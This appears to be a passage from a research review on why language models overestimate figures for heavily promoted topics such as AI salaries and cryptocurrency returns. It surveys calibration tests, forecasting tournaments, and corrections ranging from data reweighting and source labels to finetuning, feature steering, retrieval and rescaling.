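None of the interval tests described here gives a separate hit rate for AI, cryptocurrency or diets. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 258 questions about business, finance and technology, but they report hit rates by the size of the true value instead of by subject. Most models had hit rates above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, and most had rates below 65% when it was over 100,000. Topics with very large figures, such as the value of the AI market in dollars, could therefore have low hit rates whether or not they are heavily promoted. A fair comparison would use questions about promoted and unpromoted topics with true values of similar size.

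The test would also count how many true values fall below the model's intervals and how many fall above. A good 90% interval should leave about 5% on each side. If 28% fell below and 2% above, the model's estimates would be too high as well as too certain. An even split of 15% and 15% would mean that the intervals were too narrow, but it would not be evidence of hype.

### Popular answers and misplaced confidence

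The evidence on popularity is more direct for names than for numbers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models failed to recall a fact, they tended to answer with a name that was more popular than the right one or appeared more often with the subject of the question. The models were more confident in wrong answers when the signs of popularity were stronger. A correction that took popularity into account cut the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254.

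*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. Models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular their chosen answer was, while their accuracy fell from 45% for unpopular choices to 3% for popular ones. That is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the popular options in this test were nearly always wrong by design. The gap between confidence and accuracy would be much smaller on ordinary questions, where the famous answer is often correct. But when the right answer was "none of the above", the models picked it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time.

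If figures work like names, a model that doesn't know a coin's average return would fall back on the most widely repeated figure and give it with unjustified confidence. Researchers could test this on a model whose training data is public by counting how often each figure appears near the coin's name and checking whether the model gives the narrowest ranges for the most repeated figures. They would also need to test topics where the repeated figures are accurate, since a model should give a narrow range for a revenue figure that a thousand articles repeat from a company's accounts.

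### What the forecasting tournaments add

All this sits awkwardly with the record of AI systems in forecasting contests, where they now do about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws the same conclusion from another long-running comparison. On a yes/no question, the points in Wilson's contest are:

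score = 100 × log(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A gap of 20 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The latest gap means they gave it about 0.3% less.

These bots used research as well as memory. In the spring 2026 tournament, when the gap was 1.25 points, Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the contest, also entered its own bots. It says they typically searched for news, fed the results into a standard prompt, made five forecasts and submitted a combination. The prompt included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. According to its maker, the winning bot ran several research tools at once and read screenshots of the web pages that would settle the question. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, using the median for yes/no questions and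 an average of their distributions for numerical ones. On the numerical questions, the bots outscored the professionals by 3.47 points, but the sample was small.

It isn't clear which of these components raised the bots' scores. In eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one that reasoned more always scored higher, unlike in Hobor and colleagues' test. Among bots that used the same model with different search tools, one with a good news search scored higher than one with no research, but their margins of error overlapped. Metaculus also surveyed the bots' makers and compared 33 features with the scores of 42 bots. Bots that read web pages directly tended to score higher, as did those that checked similar questions or betting markets, while bots that combined several forecasts tended to score slightly lower. None of these correlations was statistically significant after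 Metaculus corrected for the number of features tested.

The near-tie is therefore good evidence that a model with current information can forecast well, but it is weak evidence about the model's numerical beliefs. A bot forecasting next month's Bitcoin price reads today's price first, so the figure it would have remembered hardly matters. Likewise, an inflated salary estimate from memory doesn't mean that a bot with a search tool would make the same mistake.

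Web search may help less with obscure statistics than with news. When Hobor and colleagues gave models web search for about 25 questions per dataset, the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, though that could have been due to chance.

The contest could also miss a bias that people share with the bots, because the bots and the professionals would tie if they overrated the chances of AI milestones equally. The spring tournament included questions about AI and cryptocurrency, but Metaculus's analysis breaks the scores down by type of question rather than by subject. Metaculus offers its data to researchers, who could compare the forecasts on those two subjects with the outcomes to see whether the forecasts were too high. Rerunning the same bots without search, on questions that closed after their training ended, would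 show how much of any error access to news had removed.

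## Trials of corrections before and after training

A correction can change the training corpus, the trained model, the prompt or the model's answer. The table lists the main corrections and the causes of error each could address. Few trials measured numerical error, and none appears to have measured it on a promoted topic.

| Remedy | Cause it could address | What researchers measured | Numerical error? |
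|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Volume, and slant if the copies lean one way | Nothing separate from other cleaning | No |
| Reweighting and quality filters | Volume or slant | Scores on general tests | No |
| Labelling text with its source | Slant | Scores on general tests, facts remembered | No |
| Finetuning on good forecasts | Slant and post-training | Forecasts of number series and share returns | Yes |
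| Turning down an optimism feature | Post-training | Whether the model calls news good or bad | No |
| Asking for base rates | Missing information | Forecasting scores | Only for probabilities |
| Supplying documents | Missing information | Forecasts of Chinese share prices | Yes |
| Rescaling answers | Any, if the error is stable | AI salaries, in a calculation below | Yes, but no trial |

### Removing copies

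Developers routinely remove duplicate text before training. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) cut a collection of web pages from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion by discarding low-quality pages and then duplicates. They trained every model in their comparison on this cleaned corpus, so the results don't measure the effect of removing duplicates.

Removing copies reduces volume, and also reduces slant if sellers' text contains more copies than independent text. Suppose 800 of 1,000 documents about the invented asset give its return as 30%, and the other 200 give the correct 5%. If 700 of the sellers' documents are copies of one press release, removing the extra copies leaves 101 sellers' documents and all 200 correct ones. The average figure falls from 25% to 13.4%.

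Removing copies works less well if each website rewrites the press release in its own words. It can even backfire when newspapers reprint a correction. If 150 of the 200 correct documents are copies of one news agency report, and the sellers' pages all differ, removing the copies raises the average to 28.5%.

### Reweighting by topic and format

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as blogs and product pages. Finance and business make up 7.5% of the cleaned corpus, health 6.5%, and science and technology 4.1%. Wettig and colleagues looked for the mixture that gave the best results on MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. Most earlier reweighting methods, such as DoReMi from 2023, aimed instead to help a model predict text like that in its corpus.

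They adapted a method called RegMix. For formats, it works like this:

1. Draw up 512 random mixtures, each of which gives every format a share of the training text.
2. Train a small model, with 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens of each mixture.
3. Measure how much probability each small model gives to the correct answers on the two tests.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts this result from the shares in the mixture.
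5. Search millions of other mixtures for the one with the best predicted result, without raising any format above 6.5 times its original share.
6. Train a larger model on text drawn in those proportions.

The predictions were fairly reliable, correlating at about 0.9 with the actual results for 50 mixtures that the researchers had held back. Training the 512 small models took about twice as much computing time as training the larger, 1.4-billion-parameter model once. Reweighting both topics and formats raised the larger model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. None of these tests measures how far a model's numerical estimates are from the true values.

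A quality filter instead rates each document and keeps the highest-rated ones. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how a language model would rate a document's educational value, while the DCLM filter favors text similar to a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Neither checks figures against official records, so a well-written but badly inflated market forecast could pass. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the average score to 54.2% and the DCLM filter raised it to 55.1%. Combining either with reweighting raised it to about 56%.

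All three methods changed the mix of formats:

| Kind of page | Original corpus | RegMix | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 19.7% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Organisations' own news, including press releases | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Articles in list form | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
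| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Each method more than halved the share of product pages, which could reduce slant. But promotion also appears in other formats, such as the blogs and news articles in which Jia and colleagues found support for dubious medical claims. The DCLM filter increased the share of blogs, and RegMix nearly doubled the share of list articles, some of which presumably recommend products.

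Reweighting training data to improve test scores can also unintentionally change the amount of text about promoted topics. The RegMix mixture raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 25.5%, and lowered finance and business from 7.5% to 3.5%. If most writing about AI falls under the first topic and most writing about cryptocurrency under the second, the training data would contain about six times as much text about AI and about half as much about cryptocurrency.

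### Why less text is not enough

Cutting a topic's volume without changing its mix does not remove the slant. The table uses the same invented asset and simple averaging learner as before. The learner starts with an estimate of 7%, which has the weight of 50 documents.

| Change to the corpus | Sellers' documents | Correct documents | Average figure | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 25.0% | 24.1% |
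| Keep a random tenth of everything | 80 | 20 | 25.0% | 19.0% |
| Keep a quarter of the sellers' documents | 200 | 200 | 17.5% | 16.3% |
| Remove 699 surplus copies of a press release | 101 | 200 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

With a tenth of the text, the learner's estimate falls only because it depends more on prior information about other investments. The documents still average 25%. Removing mainly sellers' documents lowers the estimate further, even though more text about the asset remains.

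A random cut can also remove all the corrections. If only three of the 1,000 documents give the audited figure, keeping a random tenth loses all three about 73% of the time. The model then could not learn the correct figure from text about the asset, even to answer users who ask for the audited return.

Researchers could adapt RegMix to target numerical error directly. In step 3, they would measure the probability the small models assign to recorded salaries and returns, and the search would favour the kinds of page that raise it. However, such small models may have learned too few figures for this to work, and a category such as "personal blog" doesn't separate a seller's blog from a disappointed customer's.

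### Labelling text with its source

Developers could instead keep all the text and label each document with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. After training on 160 billion tokens, their model matched the average test score of a model trained without labels on 240 billion.

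Starting the prompt with a website's address also changed the model's answers. On common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. A model trained this way might likewise give the official salary for a job after the address of a government statistics office, and an inflated one after the address of a training company. Nobody appears to have tested this.

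The labels work even when they are meaningless codes, which suggests they help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. But they need to be specific. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but that quality scores and labels for topic or format did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels could also help if they were fine-grained.

Source labels may help least with the short questions that people often ask, such as "What does a machine learning engineer earn?" In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones. When they had little context, models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading than models trained without them.

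*MAPLE* (2026) studies a problem closer to that of promoted topics, because its questions have different valid answers in different places. Keeping the web addresses of news articles during training gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond adding such information to the prompt. The right salary figure also depends on the source, since a recruiter may quote top offers while a government survey reports typical pay.

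Labels can also help models learn facts when most of the training text is useless. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports on models trained on biographies of invented people. Useful biographies made up an eighth of the text, and the rest described 100 million other people, each mentioned too rarely for the models to learn about them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the useless text reduced the amount of useful knowledge a model could store for its size by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token before every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two, and with the token and 300 appearances the loss disappeared.

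Junk data that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no damage, even without labels. Varied sales pages might therefore crowd out other facts more than reprints of one press release would. But the junk never contradicted the useful biographies, so the experiment doesn't show which of two conflicting figures a model would learn. Other experiments, described earlier, suggest that models can learn to discount a source that others contradict.

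### Finetuning towards better forecasts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to stop a model from predicting that recent trends would continue. They attribute this tendency to financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums in the training corpus, and suggest that human raters may reinforce it in post-training. Their remedy addresses both possible causes together, so it can't show which is responsible.

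The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B on questions paired with good forecasts. They left its original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added ones, typically less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

In the first test, the model saw 40 numbers from a random series and forecast the next two. After each new number, it could revise its forecast. When past numbers had no bearing on future ones, a forecast that the model had revised upwards by 10 was on average about 4.6 too high. After the model trained on about 30,000 examples that gave the mathematically best forecast, such a forecast was on average about 0.7 too high, which could be due to chance.

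The second test used real share prices. The model received a company's returns for the past 12 months, without the company's name or dates, and forecast the next month's return. The researchers trained it on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. In separate prompts, they also told the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor and warned it against extrapolating from recent trends.

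| Version | Change in the forecast when last month's return was 1 percentage point higher |
|---|---|
| Original model | +0.39 points |
| "Rational investor" prompt | +0.43 points |
| Warning about extrapolation | +0.23 points |
| Finetuned model | −0.12 points |
| Actual returns, for comparison | −0.05 points |

Finetuning corrected the direction, since high returns tended to precede slightly lower ones. The warning helped less, and the other prompt made the problem slightly worse. The warning's limited effect is similar to the result of the experiment on causes of death, in which explaining the bias to people did not improve their answers.

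However, finetuning also made the average forecast much too high. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as actual returns, while the finetuned model's averaged 2.9%. Compounded over a year, that is about 41% instead of 14%. The finetuned model was slightly better at predicting which shares would do well, but its forecasts would have badly overstated the return on the whole market. A trial on promoted topics should therefore report the signed error as well as the bias it is meant to correct.

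These forecasts depended more on data in the prompt than on what the model had learned about any company. To test the remedy on numerical beliefs, researchers could finetune a model on some official salary records and test it on others. The test records should include occupations and years absent from the training examples, to show whether the model learned a general correction or just memorised salaries. They should also include jobs unrelated to AI, to check whether the training made those estimates worse.

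### Turning down optimism

Researchers can also adjust a model's internal state while it answers. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* using a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that separates the internal state into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. One feature of the open model Gemma 2 9B responds to expressions of positive sentiment. The researchers turned this feature up or down to change the model's optimism, which they associate with post-training.

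The model classified about 2.1 million news alerts about US companies, from 2015 to 2024, as good or bad news for the company's share price. The unchanged model called 67.6% of them good news. Turning the feature down gradually lowered this share to 58.4%, and turning it up raised it to 77.4%. Telling the model in the prompt to be less optimistic lowered it to 0.2% or less. A request to "ignore the hype" might likewise turn estimates that are too high into ones far too low.

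With the optimism feature turned down, a trading strategy that followed the model's answers earned slightly more relative to its risk. But the model answered only "positive" or "negative", so the trial doesn't show whether turning down optimism also lowers a model's estimates of returns or salaries. If it does, it would presumably lower them for every topic, including those the model already estimates accurately.

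A narrower feature might avoid that problem. During the 2008 financial crisis, professional forecasters expected the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills to fall, but the model predicted a rise. The researchers strengthened a feature associated with quantitative easing, a policy in which a central bank buys bonds to lower borrowing costs, and the model then predicted a fall. They could choose this feature because they already knew what the model had overlooked. For promoted topics, the Bitcoin feature that Wu found could be tried in a similar way, but Wu used it to change portfolio shares, not estimates of returns.

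### Asking for base rates and supplying documents

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models. Most of the prompts made no significant difference, though those about base rates helped somewhat. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, such as the share of new coins that fail within five years. The study concludes that better prompts are unlikely to play a major part in improving forecasts.

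A base rate could lead a model to account for failures, but a model without documents to consult has to recall that rate from the same training text. If the text leaves out most failed coins, the recalled failure rate will probably be too low as well. Users can avoid this by taking the rate from a database that keeps delisted coins and putting it in the prompt.

Supplying documents is the most direct remedy for missing information, and it worked on average in the Chinese share price study, where relevant news removed most of the inflation in ChatGPT's forecasts. But the documents may conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that the 13 open models they tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. So ten pages repeating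 the same inflated return might outweigh one official table.

An inflated figure may also influence a model that doesn't accept it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models' estimates move towards a number in the prompt, as people's do. According to research it cites, models with low confidence are susceptible to this effect even when their own answers are accurate.

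### When the retrieved pages are promotional

Web search can replace sellers' text in the training corpus with sellers' text in the prompt. Several recent studies count the pages that AI assistants cite when people ask about products and companies:

- *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations went to the websites of the brands in question, compared with 16.8% of Gemini's.
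- In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), about 78% of 149,912 citations went to company pages.
 Only 2.9% went to the company being tracked, and most of the rest went to other businesses in its field.
- *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a network of promotional pages in China.
 By its strictest definition, the network supplied 18% of the retrievable pages that Baidu's assistant cited, and 0 to 5% for four other assistants.
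 By its broadest definition, the shares were 38% and 5 to 25%.

These counts show that retrieved text is not always independent of sellers, but they don't show that the company pages contained false figures. Company pages are a natural source for questions about products, while a question about typical pay might lead an assistant to official statistics.

A model's training can also influence what it retrieves. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three AI search systems 80 shopping questions in Italian, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. The systems cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The models already favoured popular brands without search, and search did not remove the preference. Models sometimes put a popular brand's name in their first search query, before reading any results.

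In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues asked four models to rank five product pages. The same product description ranked lower under an invented brand name than under the real one. Rewriting the page to appeal to AI systems hardly changed its rank as long as the facts stayed the same. A seller who exaggerates a figure changes the facts, so this result is little evidence that models resist inflated numbers.

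A person who wants an accurate figure should therefore give the model a specific record, such as an official wage table, or tell it which source to use, so that the correction depends less on what the search engine ranks first.

### Rescaling the answers

The simplest correction after training is to scale down all of a model's estimates to offset its average overestimate. In the salary audit by Trabelsi and colleagues, models overestimated AI salaries by 11.03% and matched non-AI salaries by 3.51%. The audit had equal numbers of both, so the pooled error was 7.27%. A single correction based on that figure would, on average, leave estimates of AI salaries too high and make estimates of non-AI salaries too low.

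| Correction | Error for AI jobs | Error for matched jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | +11.0% | +3.5% |
| Divide every estimate by 1.0727 | +3.5% | −3.5% |
| Divide AI estimates by 1.1103 and others by 1.0351 | 0% | 0% |

The pooled correction makes the overall average error zero, but estimates for AI jobs remain about 3.5% too high and those for other jobs become about 3.5% too low. The gap is still about 7 points, so someone choosing between an AI career and another one would be misled almost as much as before. Using a separate correction factor for each group removes the average error in both.

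The title-swap experiment gives a second estimate of the factor. An AI title raised the salary estimate by 7.32% more than the recorded difference in pay could explain. Dividing only the AI estimates by 1.0732 would leave them about 3.5% too high, almost the same error as in the estimates for the matched jobs. This would correct the comparison between careers but not the general tendency to overestimate.

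An average error of zero can hide large individual errors. Suppose a model's estimates for two AI jobs are 30% too high and 8% too low, an average of 11% too high. Dividing both by 1.11 makes them about 17% too high and 17% too low. The average error is now zero, but the second estimate is worse than before, and conformal prediction would only widen the range around it.

Topic factors also require a rule for assigning questions to topics. The salary audit left out ambiguous job titles, so it provides no factor for a job that is only partly about AI. A single factor would not suit every model either, because the gap between AI and matched jobs varied widely across models.

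### True values and changing hype

A topic correction needs true values, and often many of them. If a model's errors for individual jobs typically varied by 30 percentage points, measuring the average error to within 2 points would take about 860 records. Official files can supply that many salaries, but there may be few comparable records for a new diet or coin. If the exact quantity a user wants is on record, looking it up is better than correcting a model's guess. Rescaling is useful mainly for quantities that have no record but resemble others that do.

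The records also have to measure the quantity being estimated. The factors above come from the prevailing wage, a legal minimum, so they can make an accurate estimate too low. If a model correctly estimated the engineer's $135,000 salary in the earlier example, dividing by 1.1103 would give about $121,600, almost 10% too low. Factors calculated from the wages employers offered would largely avoid this problem.

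A correction factor can also become outdated when the hype about a topic fades. After a market crash, new text about the topic may be more negative, and a model trained on it may give lower figures. If a later model's AI salary estimates were 2% too low, dividing them by 1.1103 would make them almost 12% too low. A new model, a change in a model's post-training or a change in actual pay could also make the factor outdated. Whoever maintains the correction would therefore have to repeat the audit for each new model and whenever new records appear, and report the years that each factor covers.
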